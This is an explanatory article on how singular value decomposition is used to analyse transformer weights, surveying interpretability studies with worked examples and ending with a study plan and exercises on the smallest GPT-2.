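A model's weights start out random, so a random matrix is a natural baseline for a trained one. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, used the Marchenko–Pastur law, which gives the range of singular values for a large m-by-n matrix with independent random entries. If m is no larger than n, and the entries average zero with a standard deviation of σ, the range is

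$$\sigma(\sqrt n-\sqrt m)\;\le\;s\;\le\;\sigma(\sqrt n+\sqrt m)$$

For m = 768, n = 3,072 and σ = 0.02, the singular values should lie between about 0.55 and 1.66. A 768-by-768 matrix with the same σ should have singular values between 0 and about 1.11. The final version of *Small Singular Values Matter*, presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, treats the law as a "zero information hypothesis". It takes singular values that follow the law as evidence of randomness and departures from it as evidence of learning.

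The study covers BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama 3.1 8B. In all three models, the query matrices had singular values well above the range, while the singular values of the matrices that write attention results back to the stream stayed close to it. Several MLP matrices also had singular values below the range, which can't happen in a square matrix because its range starts at zero.

Staats and colleagues decomposed each layer's query and key matrices separately. A change of basis inside a head can alter the singular values of either matrix without changing W_QK, so their results don't directly describe the QK matrices of individual heads.

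Singular values also contain no information about directions, so the researchers ran the models on text and computed the principal components of each layer's inputs. For each read direction, they recorded the largest dot product with any of these components. In 768 dimensions, a random direction would score about 0.12. In a late layer of BERT, read directions of W_in scored above 0.5 at both ends of the spectrum and much lower in the middle. In Pythia, the match at the top of the spectrum appeared within the first 1,000 training steps, and the match at the bottom came later. A principal component can have a small variance, though, so a good match doesn't show that the inputs vary much along that direction.

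Deleting singular values tests their importance more directly. Staats and colleagues ranked the singular values of each matrix in Pythia, divided them into ten equal groups, and set one group to zero in all matrices of one type. They then measured the rise in perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss. Removing the largest tenth raised perplexity substantially for every type of matrix. For the query, key and value matrices, the increase shrank as the removed singular values got smaller. For the MLP matrices, removing the smallest tenth raised perplexity more than removing a group from the middle.

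Their explanation is that training can produce small singular values. The random 768-by-3,072 matrix above scales every direction by at least 0.55. If the inputs are very large along one direction, training may reduce that direction's singular value to keep it from dominating the others. The direction can still contribute more to the output than one with a larger singular value and smaller inputs.

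Small singular values seemed to matter most in fine-tuned models. When researchers removed the smallest tenth from BERT and then fine-tuned it on yes-or-no questions, the final accuracy hardly changed. When they fine-tuned first and removed the smallest tenth afterwards, accuracy fell sharply. They conclude that fine-tuning works mainly through these directions, and warn that compressing a model this way could undo its alignment training, though they did not test this. The difference may instead arise because fine-tuning can repair the damage from a deletion only if it comes after the deletion.

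A random-looking matrix can still be useful. In another experiment, the researchers trained a small image classifier with its first two layers frozen at their random starting values. It reached 46% accuracy, compared with 53.5% when all layers were trained. In both versions, they deleted singular values that made up 80% of the total in those two layers. The frozen version fell to chance, while the fully trained one stayed at about 50%. The frozen version's later layers had learned to rely on details of the random matrices.

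### Which terms of an attention score change the attention?

The SVD of a QK matrix splits an attention score into terms of the form s_k(u_k·x_i)(v_k·x_j), one per pair of singular vectors. The matrix from our earlier example, with rows (6, 8) and (4, −3), has singular values 10 and 5. Its first term multiplies the component of x_i, the vector at the attending position, along (1, 0) by the component of x_j, the vector at the attended position, along (0.6, 0.8), and scales the product by 10. The second term does the same with (0, 1) and (0.8, −0.6), and scales by 5.

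Suppose the attending position holds (1, 0.6), and the head can attend to position A, with (2, 1), or position B, with (1.2, 1.6). Leaving out the division by √d_head, the scores are

| Term | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|
| First, s = 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Second, s = 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 23 | 20 |

Softmax gives A about 95% of the attention. If we delete the first term, the scores fall to 3 and 0, and A still gets about 95%. If we delete the second, the scores are equal and A gets 50%. The first term has the larger singular value and makes up most of both scores, but it doesn't affect where the head attends.

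Sanyal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Attention*, use this property of softmax to rank the terms of a head. They run the model on a small sample of data and measure how much the tokens vary along each singular vector. The importance of a term is

$$I_k=s_k\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(u_k\cdot x)\,\operatorname{Var}(v_k\cdot x)}$$

The method then keeps the most important terms until they account for a chosen share of the head's total importance. In the last four of the 12 layers of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, keeping 70% of the importance left an average of 29 of the 64 terms per head. The model's F1 score, which measures word overlap with the right answers, fell only from 83.01 to 82.85 on questions about a text.

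The result depends heavily on the layer. With the same threshold, shortening the middle four layers instead lowered the score to about 52. The number of terms removed also doesn't show which layers are safe to shorten. In the image classifier ViT-B, one threshold saved about three times as much computation in the first three layers as in the three layers that Sanyal and colleagues identified as most redundant.

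Ranking by singular value alone sometimes did much worse than the data-based ranking. In the middle layers of RoBERTa, on questions about news articles, it gave an F1 score of 20.73, compared with 59.77, even though it kept about ten more terms per head. In ViT-B, the data-based ranking was better by less than one percentage point.

The data-based score can also miss a term that strongly affects attention. Suppose every attending position has a component of 3 along u_k, while two attended positions have components of 0 and 1 along v_k. If the singular value is 2, the term adds 0 to one attention score and 6 to the other. But the formula gives the term no importance because the variance on the attending side is zero. The term has the same effect as a constant offset on the queries.

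### Sending one signal from head to head

If a head uses only some of its terms for a task, a measure that covers the whole head can miss the connection those terms make. *Talking Heads*, by Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick, found this problem with the composition score in the smallest GPT-2, where pairs of heads that earlier experiments had shown to work together did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

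Their main test was the two-name task. After "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". In the circuit earlier researchers had described, *mover heads* copy a name to the output, and *inhibition heads* make the movers attend less to the name that occurs twice. Merullo and colleagues split each inhibition head's OV matrix into its rank-1 terms and computed each term's composition score with a mover head. In most inhibition heads, one or two terms stood out. The highest-scoring term of head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6, counting from zero) was five standard deviations above that head's average.

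They then set the singular value of the highest-scoring term to zero, in one head at a time. They measured the effect by subtracting the mover head's attention to the repeated name from its attention to the correct name. This difference generally fell by 7 to 14%, although editing head 7.3 had little effect. The drops are modest, but each edit removed only one of a head's 64 terms and left the other inhibition heads intact.

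In a second experiment, on 200 prompts, the researchers replaced an inhibition head's output with a multiple of one write direction taken directly from the weights. Changing the multiple one way made the mover head avoid the first name, and changing it the other way made it avoid the second, regardless of which name was correct. The write direction therefore carries a name's position in the list, not the name itself. Random heads and other terms of the same head did not have this effect.

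Merullo and colleagues found a similar two-dimensional channel for value composition, but none for key composition between previous-token heads and induction heads. This is plausible because a previous-token head has to pass on which of about 50,000 tokens it saw, and one or two dimensions have little capacity for that information. They also linked a three-dimensional subspace to the model's difficulty with recalling items from long lists. Intervening in this mechanism often improved accuracy on such a task by more than 20%.

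### Several functions in one head

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, asked how few singular directions the smallest GPT-2 needs for a task. They decomposed the QK and OV matrices of every head and both matrices of every MLP layer, including the constant offsets. They then trained a weight between 0 and 1 for each direction, keeping the model's predictions close to the original ones while using as few directions as possible. In the OV and MLP matrices, a direction with weight 0 still contributed to the output, but its input came from a run on a slightly changed prompt with a different answer. This kept the vectors reaching later layers similar to those they normally receive.

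Besides the two-name task, they tested choosing "he" or "she" and completing a span of years with a later year. For two of the tasks, they also report the accuracy of the reduced model and the full one:

| Task | Directions dropped | Accuracy, reduced | Accuracy, full | Same answer as full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two names | 91.3% | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Pronouns | 96.8% | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
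| Later year | 95.2% | not reported | not reported | 0.33 |

The reduced model kept most of its accuracy on the first two tasks. On the third task, it gave the same answer as the full model only a third of the time. Several years can be correct, though, so a different answer isn't necessarily wrong. The learned selection matched the original predictions better than selecting the directions with the largest singular values or selecting at random.

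Ahmad and colleagues examined what individual directions respond to in head 9.6, another head that copies names. The seventh direction's response was positive for names such as "Mary" (3.5 on average) and negative for actions such as "gave" (−4.4). The 28th also responded strongly to names, often more strongly at their first mention. The first direction responded 20 to 25 times more strongly to the first token in the text, whatever it was, than to later tokens. This resembles the previous section's finding that a matrix's top singular vector often represents something common to most inputs.

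These descriptions are based on how tokens project onto each direction, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established the causal role of every direction. They have stronger evidence for the pronoun task, where changing the strength of one direction in the model flipped its predictions between "he" and "she" every time. Learned weights also can't show that singular vectors are the right directions, because the method can only strengthen or weaken the directions it starts with. The control suggested for token lists, rotating the singular vectors among themselves, would help here too by showing whether the task then needs more directions.

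### A separate circuit for each prompt

The methods so far look for directions that matter across a whole task. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, instead ask why one head attended to one position in one prompt. The stream vector at the attending position is a sum of the token's embedding and the outputs o_m of earlier heads and MLP layers. Substituting this sum into the score gives one term for every combination of an earlier component and a singular direction:

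$$x_i^TW_{QK}\,x_j=\sum_m\sum_k s_k\,(u_k\cdot o_m)(v_k\cdot x_j)$$

In the example above, suppose the vector (1, 0.6) is the sum of an embedding, (1, 0.1), and an earlier head's output, (0, 0.5). The second term gives position A an advantage of 3, of which 0.5 comes from the embedding and 2.5 from the earlier head. If we remove the earlier head's output, A's share of the attention falls from 95% to about 62%.

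The method estimates how much each combination affects the attention weight after the softmax. It removes the most influential combination, recomputes the weight, and repeats this until the weight falls below a threshold. It does the same for the attended side, then traces each earlier head it found in the same way. The procedure needs only one ordinary run of the model. Most of the signals it found used a single singular direction.

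The resulting circuits for the two-name task were much smaller than those from the group's earlier method. A language model then wrote a short description of each signal from the token pairs that activated it most. The researchers counted a signal as interpretable if a second test could use the description to tell these pairs from random ones more often than chance would explain:

| Model | Components, before and after | Connections, before and after | Interpretable signals |
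|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest GPT-2 | 205 → 85 | 639 → 154 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 123 → 76 | 354 → 147 | 50% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 → 87 | 7,086 → 215 | 31% |

The share of interpretable signals was lowest in the largest model, and the test for interpretability requires only that a description be better than no description. The descriptions had a median accuracy of 0.60 to 0.70, somewhat below the 0.76 reported elsewhere for sparse autoencoder features.

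Tracing prompts separately also revealed differences that averaging would hide. In the smallest GPT-2, the circuits fell into two groups, depending on whether the correct name came first or second. When it came second, several earlier heads marked it with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair", and this signal led mover head 9.9 to attend to it. This is consistent with the positional signal in *Talking Heads*. When the correct name came first, the same mover head received more general signals about repeated structure. In Pythia, the circuits depended more on the wording of the prompt. In the multilingual model mGPT, prompts in different languages used many of the same components but partly different signals.

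The method searches only among singular directions, so it will describe every head in those terms, whether or not they are the natural units. In the earlier toy-model study from the same group, Franco and colleagues argued that if singular vectors line up with features, a few of them should account for most of each attention score. They found this pattern in GPT-2 and Pythia, but it could also arise because a few singular values, or a few components of the residual stream, are much larger than the rest. The traced circuits also stop at MLP layers, so they don't explain what caused an MLP to write a signal.

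### Do labels from weights predict behavior?

*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes attention heads using the singular vectors of both the QK and OV matrices. A head passes information from one token to another if the two tokens match along a pair of QK directions and the source token has a component along a read direction of the OV matrix. The OV singular values and read directions determine the length of the source token's message, and the write directions determine only where it points.

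To test this, they measured how much each of 800 words changed a model's answers to 150 questions. A famous name such as "Newton" changes the answers more than a vague word such as "he". In Llama 3.2 1B, words that changed the answers more tended to have larger components along the heads' top key-side directions and OV read directions, so heads are built to copy from them more strongly. The representations of words that changed the answers less varied more from sentence to sentence, which suggests that they take in more information from their context.

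For example, in one layer 11 head, the second pair of QK directions matched words for festivals with words for months and holidays. In one text, the head attended from "pumpkin" to an earlier "Halloween". Setting that pair's singular value to zero weakened this attention. Another pair of directions in the same head responded to place names, so calling it a "Halloween head" would be incomplete.

An automatic labelling method gave some directions nearly perfect scores. Cho and colleagues warn against relying on these scores, because the same kind of method can produce plausible labels for random directions. Many of the singular vectors scored zero, possibly because they stand for grammatical or abstract properties that are hard to see in lists of example texts.

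Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran an independent check in *Tracing Facts or just Copies*. They gave Pythia-6.9B prompts that stated something false, such as that the official language of Australia is Indonesian, and then asked it to complete the same sentence. They measured how much each head favored the true answer over the false one for different kinds of facts, and compared this with the token lists of the head's OV singular vectors, described in the previous section.

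For one head in layer 20, the lists matched the behavior. The lists contained places and languages, and the head mattered for questions about those subjects but hardly at all for questions about organizations. A head in layer 21 contributed mainly to questions about organizations, but its lists were about food, clothing and hobbies. Campregher and colleagues note that this head had much less influence overall. Still, its lists were easy to read, and an analyst relying on them would have predicted its behavior incorrectly.

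The study also found that a list can identify a head's subject without showing what the head does with it. For example, a head in layer 24 had clearly geographical lists, but it favored the false answer when the answer was a place and the true answer when the answer was a language.

### Finding query-key directions from data

An analyst can choose a property first and then find the directions that carry it, instead of decomposing weights and looking for a meaning afterwards. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, by Andrew Lee and colleagues, compares two sets of query-key pairs that differ only in whether the query and key match in the chosen property. The method averages the outer product qkᵀ over each set and subtracts one average from the other.

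For a small case, let each query and key have two entries. The first is 1 or −1, depending on the property, and the second is always 3. If both values are equally common, the averages and their difference are

$$\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&9\end{bmatrix}-\begin{bmatrix}-1&0\\0&9\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix}$$

The large shared part cancels, and the SVD of the difference has one term, along the first axis for both queries and keys. The method still uses the SVD, but applies it to a matrix built from data. The number of terms needed to reach 99% of the squared Frobenius norm is an estimate of how many dimensions the property uses.

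Lee and colleagues applied this to Llama 3.1 8B, where some heads attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category. Each of five categories (fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries) used a single dimension. When the researchers swapped two items' coordinates in this five-dimensional space, much of the attention moved from the correct item to the wrong one. Swapping coordinates in a random five-dimensional space had much less effect.

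Other properties needed more dimensions. When prompts listed objects and the boxes they were in, then asked for the box of one object, attention heads found the answer using the object's position in the list, which took two or three dimensions, and its identity, which took nine or ten. Changing both together moved most of the attention to another box, but the two properties left part of the attention scores unexplained.

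In both these findings and the SVD studies, a head that compares simple properties, such as order in a list, can use very few dimensions. The agreement is indirect because the researchers used different models and tasks. The two approaches suggest different ways of labelling the dimensions that represent an object's identity. If nine or ten dimensions represent it jointly, labelling each singular vector separately may not make sense, just as one coordinate doesn't identify a place on a map.

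The method's main drawback is that someone has to choose the property first. It can find the right directions for that property even if the model divides the information differently. In a test with known answers, it also stopped recovering the correct number of dimensions when the properties together needed more dimensions than the head had.

Another alternative starts with a dictionary of features. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, split attention scores using features from sparse autoencoders. If the attending position contains features d_a with strengths f_a, and the attended position contains features d_b with strengths g_b, then

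$$x_i^TW_{QK}\,x_j\approx\sum_a\sum_b f_a\,g_b\,(d_a^TW_{QK}\,d_b)$$

The formula is approximate because a dictionary does not reconstruct the stream exactly. Any feature on one side can interact with any feature on the other, so 20 active features at each position produce 400 terms, while the SVD of a head with 64 dimensions has at most 64. The advantage is that the terms use directions learned from the model's actual inputs, and these directions don't have to be perpendicular.

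### When perpendicular directions are a bad fit

For the previous section's two features, f₁ = (1, 0) and f₂ = (0.6, 0.8), the best head for detecting f₁ alone reads along (0.8, −0.6). This head's feature table has one nonzero entry, for f₁ with itself, and its SVD has one term. Both correctly show what makes the head attend.

But deleting the singular direction from the stream is not the same as deleting the feature. The vector f₁ has a component of 0.8 along (0.8, −0.6). Subtracting it leaves

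$$(1,0)-0.8\,(0.8,-0.6)=(0.36,0.48)=0.6\,f_2$$

The edit makes the head ignore the token, as intended, but it also turns f₁ into a weaker copy of f₂, which other heads may respond to. Deleting the term from the head's weights avoids this problem because it leaves the stream unchanged.

If a head uses both features, even the weights can be hard to read. Let it give a higher score when two tokens share either feature, with

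$$W_{QK}=f_1f_1^T+f_2f_2^T=\begin{bmatrix}1.36&0.48\\0.48&0.64\end{bmatrix}$$

The singular values are 1.6 and 0.4. The first singular vector lies along (2, 1), the direction of f₁ + f₂, and the second along (1, −2), the direction of f₁ − f₂. Neither is a feature. For a token that contains f₁, the score splits as follows:

| Term | Attended token has f₁ | Attended token has f₂ |
|---|---|---|
| First, s = 1.6 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
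| Second, s = 0.4 | 0.08 | −0.08 |
| Total | 1.36 | 1.20 |

The first term separates tokens with either feature from tokens with neither. Only the second term, whose singular value is a quarter as large, distinguishes the two features from each other. This decomposition is exact and could be useful, but an analyst who expected each singular vector to represent one feature would misinterpret both terms.

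Real heads may well have this problem. When Lee and colleagues extended their analysis to 13 categories, related categories such as countries, states and cities lay close together, so their directions are probably not perpendicular. The angle between two key directions inside a head also isn't fixed, because a change of basis can alter it without changing any scores.

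## How much of this does a newcomer need?

Introductory guides to mechanistic interpretability usually list the SVD as optional, while some researchers who analyze weights consider it essential. Both recommendations can be right because they are meant for different kinds of work. But both rest on practitioners' judgment, and none of the guides cites a comparison between people who studied the SVD first and people who didn't.

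### What the guides recommend

Nanda and Smith, in *A Barebones Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability Prerequisites*, recommend learning linear algebra from 3Blue1Brown or from Sheldon Axler's proof-based textbook *Linear Algebra Done Right*. They want newcomers to understand what a basis is, how to change it, why a vector space need not have a natural one, and how a matrix acts as a linear map. They list the SVD, orthogonal matrices and eigenvectors separately, as useful extras. They kept the guide short because they think people "wildly overestimate" the skills they need and are put off as a result.

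Of the two recommended sources, only Axler's book covers the SVD, so someone who picks the videos has to look elsewhere for it. Orthogonal matrices, one of the extras, also belong with the core. Normalization limits the residual stream's symmetry to rotations and reflections, and a reader needs to know what an orthogonal matrix is to see why that matters.

ARENA, a machine-learning course in London for people who want to work on AI safety, has similar expectations. In the call for its ninth run (October and November 2026), it asks for good Python and some knowledge of linear algebra, calculus and probability. Participants get about eight hours of preparatory material, which also covers PyTorch and einops, a library for rearranging arrays.

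Only one of the course's four main weeks is about transformers and interpretability, but low-rank products also come up in the reinforcement learning week. That week includes LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by adding the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix. For a 768-by-768 matrix and an inner dimension of 8, LoRA trains 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824.

HDU CS Wiki's *核心概念 / 知识* ("Core concepts / knowledge"), a Chinese adaptation of ARENA's prerequisites that may differ from the current version, gives a more detailed list. Students should be very familiar with linear maps, matrix multiplication, bases, rank, trace, determinant and transpose, but they don't have to master the SVD, eigenvectors or special types of matrix. The SVD still comes up in the answer to a practice question about the rank of AB, where A is n-by-m and B is m-by-l. According to the answer, the rank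 is at most the smallest of n, m and l, and in transformers m is often much smaller than the other two, so researchers use tools such as the SVD on the resulting matrices.

Neel Nanda's later advice gives the SVD slightly more weight. In September 2025, Nanda called linear algebra by far the most valuable general mathematics for the field and recommended the same videos. Nanda also suggested explaining topics to a language model, such as why the SVD works and how low-rank matrices differ from full-rank ones, and asking whether the explanation is correct. But Nanda advised spending at most a month on the whole first stage, including coding and reading. Learners can fill gaps later, when they come up in a project.

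Callum McDougall, who wrote ARENA's interpretability tutorials, makes the strongest case for the SVD. McDougall calls it key to thinking about the operations inside transformers, because matrices such as a head's OV matrix are very large and have low rank. This argument follows from the architecture and holds for every head. McDougall's second reason, that the singular vectors of trained weights are highly interpretable, is weaker. Millidge and Black's labels for such vectors varied with the labelling method, and later work found many singular directions with no clear meaning.

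Practitioners can also misjudge which tools would be useful to them. In an online discussion of how much mathematics machine-learning research requires, one participant argued that a researcher who rarely uses eigendecomposition may be held back by a poor grasp of it. The same could be true of the SVD, since people who have never learned it won't recognize the problems it would solve. Specialists may instead overrate a tool because they use it every day.

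One learner's account, *Reflections on my 5-month alignment upskilling grant*, supports starting PyTorch before completing a linear algebra course. The writer had expected to need the full course first, but found that this was "very far from true". Learning the mathematics alongside the coding worked better, and the linear algebra became useful later, when the writer began to study transformer architecture. The writer had a mathematics tutor, which many learners don't have.

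### What each task uses

| Task | Linear algebra it uses | Is the SVD needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Following activation patching | adding and subtracting vectors | no |
| Training a probe | dot products, projection | no |
| Using a sparse autoencoder | matrix times vector, dot products, directions that aren't perpendicular | no |
| Reading the 2021 framework paper | transposes, rank, change of basis, eigenvalues, tensor products, Frobenius norm | helpful for the norms |
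| Reading a weight-based circuit paper | low-rank products, singular vectors, norms | yes |

In *activation patching*, a researcher runs a model on two prompts, copies an internal vector from one run into the other, and measures how the output changes. Suppose the correct answer's logit minus the wrong answer's is 4 on the original prompt and −2 on an altered one. If copying one head's output from the original run into the altered one raises the difference to 1, the head restores half of the gap. This calculation needs only subtraction and division.

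A *probe* is a small classifier trained on a model's internal vectors. The simplest kind is a single direction w whose dot product with the stream indicates whether some property is present. If w is (0.6, 0.8) and the stream vector is (2, 1), the score is 2. Subtracting 2w leaves (0.8, −0.6), which scores 0, so this removes everything the probe detects. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said he had become a "big convert" to probes because they are simple and they work. A newcomer can do useful research with probes without decomposing a weight matrix.

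Sparse autoencoders also use mostly dot products and sums, but their feature directions need not be perpendicular, which can mislead people who are used to perpendicular axes. Suppose a dictionary contains the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The vector (1, 0) consists entirely of the first, but its dot product with the second is 0.6. A positive dot product with a feature's direction therefore doesn't show that the feature is present. The trained encoder has to distinguish features that are present from those whose directions only overlap with them.

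The 2021 framework paper is harder, though the SVD is not the main difficulty. Elhage and colleagues detect copying with eigenvalues and measure composition with Frobenius norms, which you can compute from a matrix's entries without the SVD. Their hardest notation is the tensor product. They describe second-layer attention scores with a six-dimensional tensor that tracks how earlier heads move information on the query and key sides.

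The paper also gives a good reason not to skip eigenvectors. Elhage and colleagues suspect that some heads free up space in the residual stream by deleting information. These heads attend mainly to the current token and have large negative eigenvalues. To delete a vector x, a head that attends fully to the current token must write −x, so x is an eigenvector of W_OV with eigenvalue −1. Singular values are never negative, so they couldn't distinguish this head from one that writes x and doubles it in the residual stream.

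A newcomer needs the SVD to follow papers that analyze circuits through the weights, because their arguments use it. *Talking Heads* traces signals between heads through single rank-1 terms of their OV matrices. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) applies the SVD to attention in a running GPT-2 and finds that a few terms typically account for an attention score. It uses those terms to trace signals between heads without the altered prompts that patching generally requires.

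A 2025 update in the Transformer Circuits Thread uses the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values, to define a penalty on the complexity of attention heads:

$$\bigl(\|W_{QK}\|_*\,\|W_{OV}\|_*\bigr)^{\beta},\qquad \tfrac12<\beta<1$$

The penalty is meant to separate independent skip-trigrams into different heads. Suppose one head implements two of them, and each contributes a singular value of 1 to both matrices. Both nuclear norms are then 2, so the penalty is 4^β, or about 2.83 when β is 0.75. Two separate heads would each have a penalty of 1, for a lower total of 2. At β = 1/2 the two totals would be equal, which is why β has that lower limit.

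Computing a nuclear norm takes a lot of computation, so the researchers use a proxy that takes less, the sum of the squared entries of the two factors. For a rank-1 matrix with singular value 9, factors of length 3 and 3 give 9 + 9 = 18, while factors of length 9 and 1 give 81 + 1 = 82. The smallest possible sum is twice the nuclear norm, or 18 in this example. A reader who knows only eigenvectors would have trouble following either step.

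### Which video chapters can wait

Interpretability papers rarely use the chapters on cross products or Cramer's rule. The cross product in the videos takes two vectors in three dimensions, but the residual stream has hundreds of dimensions. Cramer's rule divides by the determinant, which is zero for every head's OV matrix because the matrix has low rank.

For the same reason, the determinant of an OV matrix can't distinguish one head from another, although the wiki lists determinants as essential. The trace, which it also lists, is more useful because it equals the sum of the eigenvalues. The video on finding eigenvalues of 2-by-2 matrices helps with practice problems but not with matrices of realistic size.

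Illinois Wesleyan University's *Resources Linear Algebra* cuts much more, recommending only the first four videos and perhaps chapter 8. It describes the geometric approach as less relevant to its students, who will use PyTorch. That selection may be enough for building neural networks, but a reader interested in interpretability would miss rank, dot products and change of basis, the last of which is on Nanda and Smith's core list.

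### Sources that fill the gap

Strang's six-slide lecture on singular values is a quick way to start. Its motivation for the SVD, that data matrices aren't square, doesn't apply to attention heads, because W_OV is square.

McDougall's explanation of the SVD goes much further. It proves that the decomposition exists, shows that truncating it gives the best low-rank approximation, and relates it to PCA. It also compares the pairs of singular vectors with MLP neurons.

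McDougall also covers least squares, which has a use in training probes. The task is to find the x for which Mx is as close as possible to a target b. In the coordinates of the SVD, each component has its own solution. Adding a penalty of λ times the squared length of x gives

$$v_i\cdot x=\frac{s_i\,(u_i\cdot b)}{s_i^2+\lambda}$$

If the singular values are 10 and 1, and the components of b are 10 and 1, the solution without a penalty is (1, 1). A penalty with λ = 1 changes it to about (0.99, 0.5), halving the second component but hardly changing the first. When the rows of M are a model's internal vectors, x is a probe, so a probe trained with this penalty relies mostly on directions along which the data are large. A newcomer can train a probe without knowing this, but it helps explain why the probe might ignore a weak signal.

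McDougall's account doesn't cover how singular vectors become unstable when singular values are nearly equal, how the QK matrix is used as a scoring rule, or how to compare two heads.

A problem set in the Transformer Circuits Thread, written to accompany the 2021 paper, explains little but has readers build attention heads by writing down their matrices. The opening questions cover the rank of the QK and OV matrices and the meaning of the singular values of W_V2 W_O1, where 2 marks the later head and 1 the earlier head.

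In the first full exercise, the stream has 16 dimensions and each head has 4. The earlier head copies four coordinates of the previous token into a new place. The later head also attends to the previous token and copies one of the coordinates the earlier head wrote, plus three others, so it retrieves one number from two tokens back. The product W_V2 W_O1 contains a single 1 and fifteen zeros, so its singular values are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the heads share one dimension.

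The composition score is less informative in this case. If the later head writes its four numbers to separate coordinates, both OV matrices have a Frobenius norm of 2 and their product has a norm of 1, so the value score is 1/(2·2) = 0.25. This equals the chance level in 16 dimensions, 1/√16, so a learner can't distinguish the deliberate connection from chance by the score alone, but can see it by working through the matrices.

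Another exercise needs no SVD. The task is to construct a head that attends to the previous token when position n is represented by the point (cos αn, sin αn). The solution uses a rotation by α as the QK matrix, because this turns each position's vector into the next one's. With α at 30 degrees, the previous position scores 1, while the current position and the one two back each score about 0.87. Larger weights widen the gap before softmax. Since a rotation's singular vectors are arbitrary, the videos' picture of turning the plane explains this head better than the SVD does.

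The problem set includes only some of the answers. For more practice, Nanda suggests giving a language model the 2021 paper and asking it to write exercises on transformer internals.

### A study order with exercises

A newcomer can reasonably start with the videos on linear maps, matrix multiplication, rank, dot products, change of basis and eigenvectors. Transposes, orthogonal matrices and outer products come next and need another source, since the series barely covers them. The next step is to write code. Someone who plans to work with patching, probes or sparse autoencoders can start a small project and return to the SVD when a question about weights comes up. Someone who wants to read weights should study the SVD first, then build an attention head or two by hand before turning to a trained model.

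These six exercises use the smallest GPT-2. TransformerLens can load it, but the library's matrices are the transposes of the ones here. It is best to convert the weights to double precision, which makes rounding errors easier to recognize.

1. Confirm the rank of an OV matrix. Multiply W_O by W_V for one head and compute all 768 singular values. Only the first 64 should be clearly above rounding error. Plot those 64 separately, because the drop after them is so large that they look nearly identical on a plot of the full list.

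2. Change the basis inside the head. Multiply W_V on the left by a random invertible 64-by-64 matrix B, and W_O on the right by B⁻¹. The entries and singular values of both factors should change, while their product should stay the same.

3. Compute the SVD in two ways, first from the full matrix and then from the two thin factors with the QR method. The 64 singular values should match. Some singular vectors may have opposite signs, so compare the rank-1 terms s_i u_i v_iᵀ instead.

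4. Keep only the ten largest terms and subtract the result from W_OV. The squared Frobenius norm of the difference should equal the sum of the squares of the other 54 singular values.

5. Follow a real vector. Run the model on a sentence, save the normalized vector x that the head reads at one position, and compute s_i(v_i·x) for each term. The squares of these 64 numbers should add up to the squared length of W_OV x. Then check which term contributes most, since it may not be the one with the largest singular value.

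6. Compute one composition score in two ways. Use the previous-token head 4.11 and the induction head 5.5, and find their key score from the full 768-by-768 matrices. Then compute the norm in the numerator again from the trace formula. The two results should agree, and the score should be above the chance level of about 0.036. As a last check, move W_Q2ᵀ from the front of the product to the end before taking the norm, which reproduces the error behind the faulty 2021 diagram. The norm should change, even though the trace of the product does not.
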